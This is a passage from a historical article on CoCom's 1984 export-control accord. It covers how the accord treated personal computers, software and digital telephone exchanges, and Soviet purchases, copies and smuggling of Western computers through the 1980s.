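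This second rule addressed part of the American case, since an ordinary office computer might soon fail when exposed to dust, heat and vibration in the back of an army lorry. It did not address Perle's example, because soldiers can calculate targets on an ordinary computer at headquarters.

The accord contained three standards of ruggedization, one military and two commercial, according to Mann. The military standard, MIL-SPEC, was well defined. American military specifications list the conditions equipment must withstand, such as extreme temperatures and shocks, and a manufacturer can test a computer against them. CoCom was unlikely to approve the sale of a machine that met this standard.

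The two commercial standards referred to working environments that nobody had clearly defined. Hoydysh said the Commerce Department was working with the Defense Department on a better definition. This was difficult because civilian products vary so much. A factory computer may need a sealed case to keep out dust, and a salesman's portable has to survive an occasional fall. A well-made office computer might withstand both dust and falls even if it wasn't designed to.

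An older version of the computer entry controlled machines for aircraft and missiles if their makers rated them for continuous operation from below −45°C to above +55°C. A temperature limit that separated factory computers from office computers would have been harder to set. A low threshold would have controlled good office machines, and a high one would have exempted computers almost as tough as military ones.

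GRiD Systems, a Californian company, made a powerful portable computer in a magnesium case. NASA, one of its customers, flew the machine on the Space Shuttle. GRiD's chairman, Samuel Wiegand, told Seib and Lachica that he could see why the government wanted to control advanced products like his, but that doing so would certainly be difficult.

Portable computers could still be free from control. The San Francisco Chronicle's examples of decontrolled machines included the Kaypro, which had a metal case and a carrying handle, and the Radio Shack Model 100, a battery-powered machine about the size of a notebook. The Model 100 would have been convenient in the field, but it was slow and had little memory.

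### How the rules treated well-known models

The American rules of January 1985 divided personal computers into three groups. The newspapers named models in each group but did not always explain why a model belonged there, so the reasons in the table are inferences from the limits and the machines' specifications.

| Model | Word length | Treatment | Probable deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple II, Commodore 64, TRS-80, Kaypro, Model 100 | 8 bits | Free | Low speed and small memory |
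| IBM Personal Computer | 16 bits | American licence, with approval presumed | Speed above the limit for free export |
| IBM PC XT | 16 bits | Still controlled | Hard disk |
| IBM PC-AT | 16 bits | American licence and CoCom approval | Faster processor, with a hard disk and more memory |
| Macintosh | 32 bits | American licence and CoCom approval | Word length |

The United States thus freed the Apple II for export nine months after Perle said that the country was using the machine to target nuclear weapons, though accounts differ on how completely. The Commerce Department's Walter Olson told Lachica that companies could freely export the Apple I and II series and the TRS-80. Five weeks later, Sanger wrote that the basic Apple models still needed a licence and that only outdated machines that American manufacturers no longer sold were exempt.

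Olson's statement is better evidence for the basic Apple II. Arnold & Porter's comparison, from later in 1985, also lists the Apple IIc as free. Extra equipment may explain some of the disagreement. The Apple IIc had 128 kilobytes of memory, or 1.05 million bits, just under the limit of 1.15 million, so even a small memory expansion would have put it over.

Ashdown had warned in July 1984 that the United States could still veto the export of even a simple machine, such as an Apple II or a Sinclair ZX Spectrum, if it had networking, software development tools or virtual memory, a technique that uses disk space as if it were main memory. According to Hansard, Channon replied that Ashdown was exaggerating. The Apple II's release from control supports Channon on basic machines. Ashdown had a point about networking, though, since the later Hong Kong rules controlled even slow computers designed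 for local area networks.

The British company Applied Computer Techniques planned to contact all of its 20 to 30 component suppliers, most of them American, before it sold anything in the East. It worried that they might object to their parts going there, even if CoCom allowed the sales.

The IBM Personal Computer was in the middle group. An American exporter needed approval from the Commerce and Defense departments, but officials told Sanger that such machines were "presumed to be exportable". Officials could stop a shipment only if it looked suspicious or included more machines than a single licence allowed. The Pentagon thus kept its check on large orders of 16-bit machines, which had been its main concern, but lost its check on 8-bit machines.

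The PC XT had the same processor as the ordinary IBM Personal Computer, so neither word length nor processor speed can explain why it faced stricter treatment. Its main addition was a 10-megabyte hard disk. Channon told parliament that CoCom had freed lower-performance floppy disk and cartridge tape drives, but that every hard disk drive would still need a licence. A buyer could get around this by importing an ordinary IBM Personal Computer and adding a smuggled hard disk.

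The PC-AT also had a 16-bit processor, but Sanger placed it with the Macintosh among the machines that needed CoCom's approval. The AT's processor was considerably faster than the XT's and supported virtual memory, and IBM sold the machine with a larger hard disk. So the accord did not simply replace the PDR with word length as the criterion for control.

Word length was probably decisive for the Macintosh. The first model had 128 kilobytes of memory, which was within the limit for free export, and a floppy disk drive but no hard disk. If its processor added in about 2 microseconds and multiplied in about 10, with 48-bit instructions, its PDR was about 18 million. That was too fast for free export but well within the range for national discretion, so it would not have gone to CoCom because of speed alone. A version with four times the memory was also on sale by 1985, but its memory may have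 counted against it.

*West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* reported in 1988 that the Macintosh remained under export control even as the United States was preparing to release most 16-bit machines, including the PC XT. At about that time, Apple's chairman, John Sculley, needed approval from both the Commerce and Defense departments to take a Macintosh on a business trip to Moscow. He got it only after lengthy delays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. PC Makers See No Immediate Surge in Soviet Bloc Sales*.

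## Software and telephone exchanges

The July 1984 accord took software and telephone exchanges out of item 1565, the computer entry, and gave each its own entry. Mann reported that the same three entries appeared in CoCom's list and in the American one, where 1565A covered computers, 1566A software and 1567A communications switching. Both new entries made sales harder, while most of the changes to the computer entry made them easier.

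The processing data rate (PDR) was of little use for software. An exporter calculated it from a machine's published execution times, but a program's execution time depends on the machine that runs it. A program for designing circuits may take hours on a small computer and minutes on a large one, but the know-how in it is the same. Unlike a minicomputer, software could also be copied, so one licensed tape could supply every suitable computer in the buyer's country.

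An exchange does contain a processor with a PDR, but even a slow processor can run the telephones of a town.

### Software before the accord

Until 1984 the American rules treated most software as technical data, the legal category for know-how such as blueprints and operating manuals. Flowe (1985), a Washington export lawyer, explains in *Export Licensing of Computer Equipment and Technology* that the tape or disk holding a program was a commodity, so one sale came under two sets of rules. Some exporters argued, in Flowe's view persuasively, that certain programs were neither technical data nor commodities and that no control applied to them.

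Four kinds of software did count as commodities:

- programs that a firm exported together with a computer
- programs for numerically controlled machine tools
- programs for designing integrated circuits
- programs that controlled encryption equipment or did its work

In each case the government controlled the program because of the equipment or product it served. CoCom's review added two more kinds of program to the American list in March 1984: those for equipment that made or tested printed circuit boards, and those for precision measuring systems.

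For other software, the destination mattered most. An American firm could send most programs to West Germany under a general licence, a standing permission for anyone who met its conditions. The customer had to promise in writing not to pass the program on to the Soviet bloc. To sell the same program in Hungary, the firm normally had to apply for an individual licence. Arnold & Porter therefore noted that the United States already controlled software exports to communist countries when CoCom agreed to do so. The accord mainly brought the other fourteen members closer to American practice.

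### What the new entry covered

The San Francisco Chronicle reported that the entry applied to advanced software, including programs for linking computers, computer-aided design and manufacturing programs, artificial-intelligence programs that simulated complex reasoning, and higher-level programming languages such as Ada, which the US Defense Department used.

The case for control was stronger for chip-design software than for the programming language Ada. A good program for designing chips contains know-how that could directly help an arms industry, which was the second of CoCom's strategic criteria. Ada's definition was a public document, so a control could at most keep a buyer from getting a good compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions.

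The American text defined a program as a sequence of instructions in, or "convertible into, a form executable by an electronic computer". This wording covered source code, the version that programmers write and a compiler translates. Source code is often worth more to a foreign buyer than the compiled program, because it shows how the program works and lets the buyer change it.

Software was defined as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". This covered every copy of a program on tape and, on a literal reading, a printed listing, but not the knowledge in a programmer's head. According to Ashdown's speech in Hansard, Richard Perle of the Pentagon wanted to control that knowledge too, and thought that people with computer knowledge should in some circumstances need an export licence to leave the country. The American rules went some way towards this by applying the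 broad definition of an export of technical data to all software. The Chronicle warned that the rules could limit technical discussions of software with foreigners at American universities.

The entry sorted software into five categories: development systems, programming systems, maintenance systems, operating systems and applications. It also set technical limits, some of which probably came from the hardware rules. Hong Kong's later rules, for example, set a limit of twelve tape drives for operating systems. Such a limit caps the size of the computer installation a program can manage, which is the closest equivalent to a speed limit for software. The limits were hard to apply. Donald Weadon, the export adviser, said the formulas "will challenge even the most talented computer engineers".

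Under the largest exemption, software for a computer was generally free of restrictions once the authorities had approved the machine. Without this rule, a buyer could have received a licensed minicomputer and then waited months for the operating system. The exemption rested on the assumption that the programs would stay on the approved machine, but nothing physically prevented copying, and the main restraint was contractual. Flowe thought exporters could often satisfy the American demand for a written promise with an ordinary licence clause forbidding the customer to copy or distribute the program without permission.

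### The protests of 1985

The Commerce Department's new rules, published on 31 December 1984, classified the listed software as a commodity. Under the American system, exporters therefore now needed an individual licence to send it to any country except Canada, even to other CoCom members such as Britain and Japan.

The Association of Data Processing Service Organizations and other industry groups protested that the rule would put American firms at a disadvantage without stopping the diversion of sensitive programs to the East. Kristof (1985), in *U.S. Eases Software Trade Position*, reported the department's retreat that April. William Archey, the acting assistant secretary, called it a "clarification". He said that examining thousands of such transactions did nothing for national security, and that customers' written promises already gave the government some idea of where software was going.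 He also argued that programs were less likely to leak through allied countries now that all of CoCom had the same policy towards the East.

The department published the amendment on 26 April 1985. It moved the software rules from the commodity list to the regulations on technical data, which removed the need for individual licences in non-communist countries, apart from China and Afghanistan. The controls on sales to the Soviet bloc remained. A transition clause had allowed firms to ship existing orders under the old rules until 29 April, so many exporters may never have felt the full effect of the December text.

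Archey's argument about customers' promises was weak on security grounds, since a dishonest customer would sign one too. But individual licences would have offered little more security. As Kristof pointed out, a firm could send software abroad instantly by telephone or satellite, and some of the most complex programs fitted on a floppy disk in a shirt pocket. Customs officers could stop a crated computer at a port, but they had almost no chance of noticing a program sent by telephone.

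British software firms had less success. Department of Trade and Industry officials met the Computer Services Association on 14 November and 14 December 1984 (Hansard, 1984), and Channon promised to take the industry's views into account in the new licensing arrangements. By then CoCom had settled the substance, so the association could influence only how Britain would apply it.

The American firms were complaining about a US rule that their government could repeal alone, while the British firms were worried about the agreement, which Britain could not change without the consent of fourteen other governments.

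### How a stored-program exchange works

In an electromechanical telephone exchange, the digits a caller dials operate switches that connect one line to another. Engineers have to alter the wiring to change how the exchange behaves. In a stored-program exchange, a computer controls the switching. Its processor checks the lines many times a second for telephones that have been picked up. It records the digits the caller dials, looks up the destination in its memory, finds a free path and sets the switching circuits to make the connection. When the callers hang up, it frees the path and records the charge. Engineers can change any of these steps by loading a new program.

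The first exchanges of this kind still switched speech as an ordinary electrical wave. A digital exchange also turns the speech into numbers. It measures the wave 8,000 times a second and records each measurement in 8 bits, so each direction of a call takes 64,000 bits per second. Time-division multiplexing lets many calls share one line by sending their measurements in separate time slots, and the standard European line carried 30 calls this way. The exchange connects two callers by moving each measurement from one caller's time slot to the other's.

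A PDR limit would have missed most exchanges because the processor sets up the calls, while separate circuits carry the speech. Suppose an exchange has 10,000 lines, and each makes two call attempts in the busiest hour, or about 5.6 attempts a second in total. If each attempt takes 20,000 instructions, the processor must carry out about 111,000 instructions per second. At the rough ratio of 32 bits of PDR per instruction, its PDR is about 3.6 million bits per second. The traffic and instruction figures are invented but reasonable. Under the accord, a government could license an ordinary computer of that speed for sale to the Soviet Union on its own authority.

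If 1,000 calls are in progress at once, the switching circuits carry 128 million bits of speech per second, but the PDR formula does not include this traffic.

### The value for military command

In *Digital SPC Switching Technology*, Fischman and Jorstad (1990) of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, described what armed forces could gain from digital exchanges. They start from the fact that armed forces in every country use the civilian telephone system for administrative and strategic communications. A modern exchange in a Soviet city would therefore serve the army as well as the public, whatever the contract said about civilian use.

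Several functions that telephone companies wanted for commercial reasons would matter more in a war. Adaptive routing sends a call by another path if the first is busy or out of order, so the network keeps working after an attack cuts some of its lines. Multi-level pre-emption gives some calls priority over others on crowded lines, which lets a commander get through in a crisis. Common channel signalling uses a separate channel for the messages that set up and control calls, which makes connections faster and more reliable. One maintenance centre can find faults in many exchanges and reassign telephone numbers remotely, so a headquarters that had to move could keep its number.

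The two techniques at issue, stored-program control and digital switching, were already in military use. Britain's General Electric Company (GEC), one of the firms that developed System X, made a military communications system that used both. According to *GEC MX-1*, a product description, the system was compatible with existing public exchanges. Military field equipment needed features that a city exchange did not, such as tougher construction and secure transmission, but Fischman and Jorstad thought a country could easily develop them from the civilian technology.

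This was a serious military case, but it fitted CoCom's strategic criteria badly. The criteria concerned weapons and arms production, and a telephone exchange that improves command does not contribute directly to either. In January 1982 the United States had tried to widen the criteria, and its allies had refused. The switching entry gave it much of what it had wanted, for one product.

The Americans could have replied that selling an exchange also transferred know-how. Fischman and Jorstad noted that exporting countries almost always had to agree to transfer their latest technology to win a contract, and often to set up a local factory. Even a buyer that wanted only the equipment received special software, extensive documentation and help with maintenance. That argument fits the second criterion better, although it supports a ban on factories and source code more than a ban on finished exchanges.

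### The interest in listening

Western intelligence agencies had a further reason to care what kind of telephone network the Soviet bloc used, because calls on an old network were easier to overhear. If a call passes through a mixture of old and new exchanges, equipment along the way has to convert the signal from digital to analogue and back, which makes it difficult to encrypt the call at one end and decrypt it only at the other. In a fully digital network, the encrypted bits can travel the whole way unchanged. Fischman and Jorstad list better end-to-end encryption among the military attractions of digital switching.

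No government said in 1984 that it restricted telephone exchanges to protect its ability to eavesdrop, and the evidence for this motive is indirect. The clearest hint dates from 1991, when CoCom loosened its rules. Tech Monitor reported that overland fibre-optic cable might remain barred to the Soviet Union while an undersea cable might be allowed, because the undersea cable was thought easier for the Americans to tap. The report concerned cables, not exchanges, but a government that considered eavesdropping when it restricted cables would have had reason to do the same for the rest of the telephone network.

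### Britain's System X

System X was a British digital telephone exchange. The Post Office and its suppliers began planning it in 1968, and three companies, GEC, Plessey and STC, designed it with the Post Office. According to the Science Museum Group's *System X prototype microcircuit from digital switching subsystem*, the first exchange opened at Baynard House in London on 1 July 1980, and people called the system the "great white hope" of British manufacturers, who intended to sell it around the world.

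According to Ashdown's account in Hansard, Perle said in an interview on 23 March 1984 that the United States wanted to stop exports of the System X exchange because it had a stored-program facility. Perle also spoke about Apple computers and nuclear weapons in that interview.

Perle's answer was a sound reading of the old rules. The computer entry had long covered almost any machine with a stored program that could be changed without rewiring, including System X and every comparable exchange, such as Ericsson's AXE, the French E10 and ITT's System 12. But his answer was much too broad as a statement of military risk, since it would have applied equally to an office switchboard with a microprocessor. Perle also did not mention the functions that made the American case strong, such as pre-emption and rerouting.

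The accord barred every member country from selling advanced electronic exchanges to the East, so GEC and Plessey lost that market until 1988, as did their competitors. Despite Ashdown's suspicions about American trade motives, the accord did not single out the British exchange.

The makers of System X probably lost little through the embargo, since cost and size seem to have held the system back more. In February 1986, a minister told parliament that the only orders for System X from outside the United Kingdom had come from St Vincent, Jersey and Guernsey (Hansard (1986)). The embargo cannot explain the lack of orders from Australia, Brazil or Saudi Arabia, where CoCom did not prevent sales and other Western suppliers did well. In 1987 GEC and Plessey prepared to try the export market again, with a version a fifth the size of the one they sold at home. Tech Monitor linked this effort to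 the end of British Telecom's development funding.

### The ban until 1988

The members agreed to keep advanced electronic exchanges under a temporary embargo until 1988, with sales to the East before then allowed only by special exception. The entry also controlled particular functions, some of which remained restricted in 1990, after CoCom had relaxed the rules. The day after the American rules appeared, the San Francisco Chronicle said that the United States had yet to issue its regulations on telecommunications equipment. This can hardly refer to exchanges, since both Flowe and Mann found a switching entry in the December text.

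Manufacturers were competing for the post-embargo market within weeks. The French state-owned firm Alcatel-Thomson offered Bulgaria an exchange for delivery in 1988, once the ban had ended. According to JPRS, the Americans called this looking for loopholes. A diplomat from another leading member told *NRC Handelsblad* that France could count on support because its offer followed the letter of the agreement. The Dutch trade minister, Frits Bolkestein, also held that the accord banned deliveries until 1988 but not offers.

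The distinction mattered commercially because a telephone administration that has chosen one system tends to buy extensions, spare parts and new software from the same supplier for decades. A firm that signed a contract in 1984 could therefore secure a national market before it delivered anything. If the American interpretation had prevailed, the embargo would in effect have lasted several years beyond 1988, because large exchange contracts take a long time to negotiate and carry out.

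Hungary offered the larger contract. It wanted digital technology for its telephone system, and the Vienna magazine *Profil* valued the deal at 2 billion schillings for the Austrian bidders. Ericsson, from neutral Sweden, withdrew voluntarily, explaining that Washington would in any case refuse to let its American suppliers send the components. Two Austrian firms, Kapsch and Schrack, still hoped to win the order with technology licensed from Northern Telecom of Canada. In August the *Financial Times* reported that Northern Telecom had also withdrawn, although Schrack's spokesman found this hard to believe.

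That left Standard Elektrik Lorenz, the West German subsidiary of the American company ITT, as the favourite. The firm expected the West German government to obtain approval and hoped to begin deliveries in 1987, a year before the embargo expired. An employee of Schrack predicted that CoCom would clear the Germans but not the Austrians, because officials would consider a "quasi American" company easier to control. An Austrian official, Ferdinand Lacina, planned to travel to Paris to plead for the Canadian licence, but Austria had no vote there.

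The employee worked for a losing bidder, and ITT's subsidiary did not yet have permission, so the episode does not prove favouritism. The ban also affected countries outside CoCom. Ericsson gave up a lucrative contract without asking for permission, because it depended on American parts and expected a refusal. The neutral firms risked an American veto and had no government in the committee to bargain for them.

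### Who gained more

The United States got more of what it wanted on software and telephone exchanges than on computers. Most well-known computers became easier to sell to the East, but the control list gained its first general entry for software, and the members barred sales of advanced exchanges for about four years. According to press accounts that Flowe summarises, these restrictions were part of the deal to release simple computers.

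The form of the rules helps to explain the division. Negotiators can compromise on a speed limit by choosing a figure between their positions, and each increase frees another group of machines that firms already make and want to sell. The Europeans knew which machines those were and pressed for their release. A list of software functions leaves less room for compromise, because a networking program is either on the list or off it. The software rule also changed little for the Americans, whose exporters had long needed licences for the East, but it placed a new restriction on their competitors. For telephone exchanges, the members bargained over the year in which the ban would end, and the Europeans obtained an end date for what might otherwise have been an open-ended embargo.

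Of the two American gains, the software entry was broader on paper, but the telephone ban was much easier to enforce. Only about a dozen companies supplied most digital exchanges. An exchange filled a room or more, and the supplier's engineers usually had to install it and adapt its software to the local network, so a Soviet ministry could not easily acquire a working national system in secret. Software had thousands of sellers and was easy to move secretly.

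## What the Soviet bloc bought, copied and smuggled

In early February 1985, five weeks after the new American rules took effect, the Soviet Union was negotiating to buy large numbers of Western personal computers, its first attempt to buy them on the open market. Company executives told Sanger that the Russians were discussing several thousand machines, possibly tens of thousands, for schools and scientific institutes. Nobody had a reliable total, because the enquiries had spread to dealers and trading companies in Britain, France, West Germany and Japan. An IBM official thought Moscow had clearly set aside some hard currency, money that Western sellers would accept, but did not know how much.

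### Computers for Soviet schools

Much of the demand came from a plan to teach schoolchildren about computers. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985), the Politburo had endorsed putting as many as 10 million personal computers into schools over a decade. A compulsory course was to start in September 1985, with a version for schools that had no computers. Andrey Yershov, the academician in charge of the school projects, estimated that the first stage alone needed a million machines. Soviet factories planned to deliver about 1,300 to schools in 1985.

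Soviet officials therefore approached many foreign suppliers. In December 1984 the Academy of Sciences ordered 50 IBM PC XTs and said it intended to buy 10,000 within the next year or so. In March 1985 a trade organisation asked about a large number of Apple IIe and IIc computers. An Australian manufacturer was close to a deal to supply 5,000 machines for a trial in 300 schools, and might later have equipped 80,000 schools. At 16 computers per school, that would have required almost 1.3 million machines.

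Known purchases were much smaller. In July 1985 a Japanese trading company outbid 26 computer firms, including Apple, for a contract to supply 4,000 eight-bit computers and some printers. It was the first Soviet contract for Western or Japanese personal computers that the CIA knew of. The agency expected purchases for the whole school year to reach only 4,000 to 5,000.

Purchases on that scale were far below the million machines a year that Peter Harding of Oric had forecast in 1984, though he was forecasting for all of Eastern Europe. Other Europeans had been more cautious. Calonius and Karlin reported that Sinclair had sold 400 of its cheapest computers to Czechoslovakia and had no further orders in prospect. The head of the French maker Thomson said of the Soviets, "they don't have a lot of money there."

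The shortage of hard currency only partly explains why the purchases were so small. The CIA put the Western price of the decontrolled eight-bit machines at $100 to $500. At the top price, 100,000 would have cost $50 million, about what the Soviet Union spent on Western machinery orders in an average week in 1978 and 1979. Moscow could have paid for that many if it had ranked school computers above other imports. But ten million would have cost $1 billion to $5 billion, not counting printers, spare parts and repairs.

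The CIA gave other reasons. Most schools could not maintain computers, and some Soviet scientists and industrialists feared that imports would stifle the domestic industry. Party and police officials worried that a personal computer with a printer could become a private printing press.

Soviet computer purchases still depended on money years later. In the late 1980s Tech Monitor put Soviet debts to Western banks at $37 billion and reported that several British firms, including Acorn and Sinclair, had been negotiating with Moscow for three years. In September 1989 Soviet officials chose a small Californian company, Phoenix Group International, over 16 competitors to supply school computers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Pick Irvine Firm to Supply PCs for Schools* (1989), the company won because it offered favourable financial terms and agreed to help the Soviets build their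 own machines.

Ending the embargo on eight-bit computers changed little for the intended buyers. The rules mattered more for 16-bit machines. The PC XT remained under export control, and the Soviets most wanted a complete Western-built factory for computers of that class. In December 1984, Soviet officials and a British firm discussed a plant costing up to $10 million, but American and CoCom rules prohibited such a sale.

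### Copies of Western machines

The bloc had been copying Western computers since the late 1960s. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates when Western machines and their Soviet equivalents first reached customers. The table combines the CIA's estimates with the dates of two other copies.

| Copy | Original | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| SM minicomputers (Soviet Union) | Digital Equipment PDP-11 and Hewlett-Packard models | 4 to 6 years |
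| Agat personal computer (Soviet Union) | Apple II | 6 years |
| Ryad mainframes (Soviet Union and allies) | IBM System/360 and System/370 | 7 to 8 years |
| K 1840 supermini (East Germany) | VAX-11/780 | 10 years |

Dates of first delivery understate how far the copies lagged behind the originals. The CIA thought that taking quality and production volume into account would add several years to the minicomputer lag and about four to the mainframe lag. Digital Equipment had installed almost 100,000 PDP-11s by the end of 1981, after about a decade of production. That year, the Soviet factory in Kiev was planning to make 1,500 units of its main copy.

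The Agat had similar trouble, although the Apple II it copied was a simple machine. Western users found the Agat unreliable and 15 to 30 per cent slower than the Apple II. One of them, quoted in Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up*, said the Soviets could not export it to the West "even if they gave it away".

Some of the bloc's mainframes were nevertheless faster than the machines CoCom members could readily sell it. The Soviet ES-1060, a Ryad model, reached its first customers in about 1978. Soviet sources gave fixed-point times of 0.25 to 0.30 microseconds for addition and 1.5 to 1.8 for multiplication, and floating-point times of 0.8 for addition and 2.3 for multiplication. Assuming 32-bit instructions, 16-bit fixed-point operands and 32-bit floating-point operands, CoCom's formula gives a PDR of about 99 million bits per second, about twice the 48 million above which a Western sale needed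 every member's consent. The CIA considered the Soviet figures too optimistic, but even if every operation took twice as long, the PDR would still be about 49 million.

The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority military and civilian projects, while ordinary users faced shortages, delays and poor maintenance. Soviet magnetic disks were about a decade behind American ones. A Soviet institute might therefore have wanted a Western computer for qualities the PDR did not measure.

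Copying a VAX was a further step because it was a 32-bit machine with virtual memory. Robotron, the East German state computer maker, began work on a copy of the VAX-11/780, the K 1840, in Dresden in August 1985 because the embargo made 32-bit minicomputers unavailable. It had a working prototype in April 1987 and started production in June 1988, ten years after the 1978 date the CIA gave for the original. The K 1840 ran 1.1 million instructions per second, about as fast as the original.

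Robotron started after seven of those ten years had passed and took less than three years to develop its machine, so the late start accounts for most of the lag. By 1990 the firm had delivered 217 machines at 1.9 million East German marks each. It had also copied the smaller MicroVAX II and built 20 prototypes of a faster model. Production stopped in mid-1990, when German monetary union exposed Robotron to Western competition. Its customers had bought the copy because they could not get or afford the original.

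Other countries in the bloc also made VAX-compatible computers, including the Soviet SM 1700, the Romanian Coral 8730 and several models in Hungary's TPA series. Hungary had such machines as early as 1983, but some of them apparently contained genuine Digital Equipment processors under a Hungarian name. The date given for a "clone" can therefore be the date when Western hardware was bought or diverted, which makes the bloc's own engineering look faster than it was.

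In March 1985 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to produce its first 32-bit minicomputer by the end of the year. It thought the VAX-11/750 would be easier to copy than the 780, because the 750's processor had four circuit boards and the 780's had 23. The 1984 accord had just made the 750 easier to buy, while the 780 still required a general exception. The accord separated the two models by speed, without regard to how easily they could be copied.

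### The VAX shipment of 1983

On 9 November 1983, West German customs officers in Hamburg stopped a shipment of American computer equipment on its way to the Soviet Union. In *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan*, Regan (1983) thanked the West German finance minister for his officers' work. The equipment was part of a consignment built around the VAX-11/782, a two-processor version of the VAX-11/780. Swedish customs officers seized more of the consignment over the following months.

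Richard Mueller, a West German who controlled more than sixty companies, was behind the shipment. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites* (1984), the equipment went from the United States to one of Mueller's firms in South Africa, then to another in West Germany, and then to Sweden, the last stop before the Soviet Union.

The first leg was legal on paper because the US Commerce Department had approved the sale to the South African firm, Microelectronics Research Institute, although officials already suspected the firm of diverting American technology. Agres (1985), in *Technology protection stirs inter-agency war*, reports that a senior Defense Department official blamed Commerce for not consulting the Pentagon. A stricter CoCom speed limit would not have stopped this sale, because the declared buyer was outside the communist bloc.

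In December 1983 Regan and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger showed the computer to the press and said it could have helped the Soviets make "vastly more accurate" and more destructive weapons. The allies were then in the second round of their talks, and the display gave Washington a concrete example to support tight controls on superminis. According to Tech Monitor, the Defense Department traded the seized machines to the US Air Force for an old IBM mainframe. A sign in the computer room dedicated it to the KGB, "which funded this project", and the department used it to track export licences.

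The authorities recovered seven of the fifteen containers. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official responsible for trade security, said that most of the equipment had reached the Soviet Union, and the magazine conservatively estimated the gain at five years of computer research and development. That estimate is hard to accept, because owning a few computers does not give a country the factories to make them. Fifteen months after the seizure, the CIA still expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind throughout the 1980s.

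Other VAXes probably reached the Soviet bloc as well. Mueller had bought two VAX-11/780s from Digital Equipment's West German subsidiary between 1981 and 1983, although he had been on an American list of forbidden customers since 1981. Time reported that American officials assumed these machines had gone to the bloc but could not prove it.

According to the Computer History Museum's *VAX Russian clone documents*, agents from an unnamed American agency told two Digital Equipment employees that the Soviet military was using a diverted VAX to run an SS-20 missile complex. The agents brought a printed Russian slogan that they said had been on the machine, and translated it as "VAX: When You Care Enough to Steal the Very Best". The reference to stealing is not in the Russian. The company liked the agents' version enough to engrave it on a later VAX chip. The account of Soviet military use rests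 on the word of officials who were trying to interest the company in security.

Smuggling continued after the bloc had its own copies. In December 1988, six months after the K 1840 went into production, American customs officers arrested a man in Miami for allegedly trying to ship a $1.1 million VAX 8800 to Bulgaria, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. The K 1840 was a copy of the 1978 VAX, which its maker had already replaced with faster machines.

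### How much of the lag the embargo caused

American officials argued that illegal purchases were doing serious damage. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two Soviet programmes. One collected documents and single samples, including material on the IBM 370 for the engineers who copied it. The other bought manufacturing and test equipment in larger numbers for production lines. The Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics since the early 1970s.

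About 76 per cent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most significant for military research had probably been under some form of Western control or classification. CoCom and the Western governments had evidently chosen to control many of the things the Soviet military wanted, but the Soviet military had obtained them anyway. The 76 per cent figure excludes whatever the Soviets tried and failed to get. According to the same paper, agents met only about a third of Soviet requests for hardware and documents each year.

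The paper is more convincing on the causes of Soviet dependence, because its explanation there goes against its emphasis on theft. It attributes the dependence to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West. The CIA's March 1985 assessment lists similar causes and adds that managers met production quotas at the expense of quality, and that design institutes designed products their factories could not make.

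One sale came close to testing what Soviet industry could do without an embargo. In the 1970s a Japanese firm sold the Soviet Union a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, a durable type of computer memory with military uses. The Japanese handed it over in December 1976, with documentation that should have enabled the Soviets to build more such plants. The factory could make 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, about 4 per cent of its capacity for that period, which was unusually low even for a new factory. The CIA's account attributes the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals rather than to the Japanese equipment.

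Historians have also found older problems. In 1959 the Soviet military computer pioneer Anatoly Kitov proposed that the armed forces share their computers with civilian planners over a network. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023) recounts that the military rejected the idea and dismissed Kitov from his post. *Zwischen Planwirtschaft und IBM* (Herrmann, 2012) describes rival Soviet developers in different places who pursued their own designs and hardly communicated, though no Western export rule forced them to work that way.

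The embargo did keep 16-bit computer factories out of the Soviet Union, and it forced buyers of a VAX to pay smugglers, wait for a copy or get approval from fifteen governments. According to the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), controlling mass-market computers was useless, but denying a country manufacturing equipment limited its ability to develop its own production. That would make the controls on factories more important for the Soviet industry than the speed limits on finished machines. The speed limits mainly affected how many good computers ordinary civilian users could get.

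The two causes are hard to separate further because they affected each other. Leese argues that the Soviets cut back their own computer development in the 1970s because the West seemed willing to sell, and turned increasingly to theft as they came to doubt that this would last. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010), a study of the 1960s, also reports that changes in Western controls led to changes in Soviet policy. If so, the embargo helped keep the Soviet Union copying, which meant always starting later than the West. But Soviet leaders also chose to copy IBM to save the cost of developing their own software.

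Estimates of the Soviet lag cannot separate these causes either. Richard Perle told Congress that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in computers and microelectronics from ten or twelve years in the mid-1960s to between three and five. The CIA's figures for 1985 ranged from three years for memory chips to more than ten for high-performance disks, and in late 1988 American specialists still put the general lag at about five to ten years. A steady lag could mean that the embargo was holding the Soviets back, or that their own system would have kept them behind without it. The slow sales of decontrolled personal computers and the output of the Yerevan factory support the second explanation, but neither shows how many VAXes or chip factories Moscow would have bought if CoCom had allowed it, or how well it would have used them.

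## How the limits were overtaken and replaced

The United States put the 1984 limits into effect on 1 January 1985. By September 1991 CoCom had lifted controls on most of the computers they covered, partly because machines had become faster. These included minicomputers faster than the VAX-11/780, whose sale to the Soviet bloc had needed the consent of every member. CoCom and its successors then twice changed how they measured computer performance, and the United States kept raising its own thresholds to keep up with the market.

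### The retreat of 1988 to 1991

The first large concession was part of a bargain over enforcement. In 1987 the allies learned that subsidiaries of Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik had illegally sold the Soviet Union machines that helped its navy make submarines quieter. Members of the US Congress demanded trade sanctions. In January 1988 officials from sixteen governments, now including Spain, met at Versailles and agreed to shorten the control lists and spend more on enforcing the remaining controls. According to *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*, the United States had already indicated that it would release most 16-bit personal computers. These included the PC XT, which the 1985 rules had still restricted because of its hard disk.

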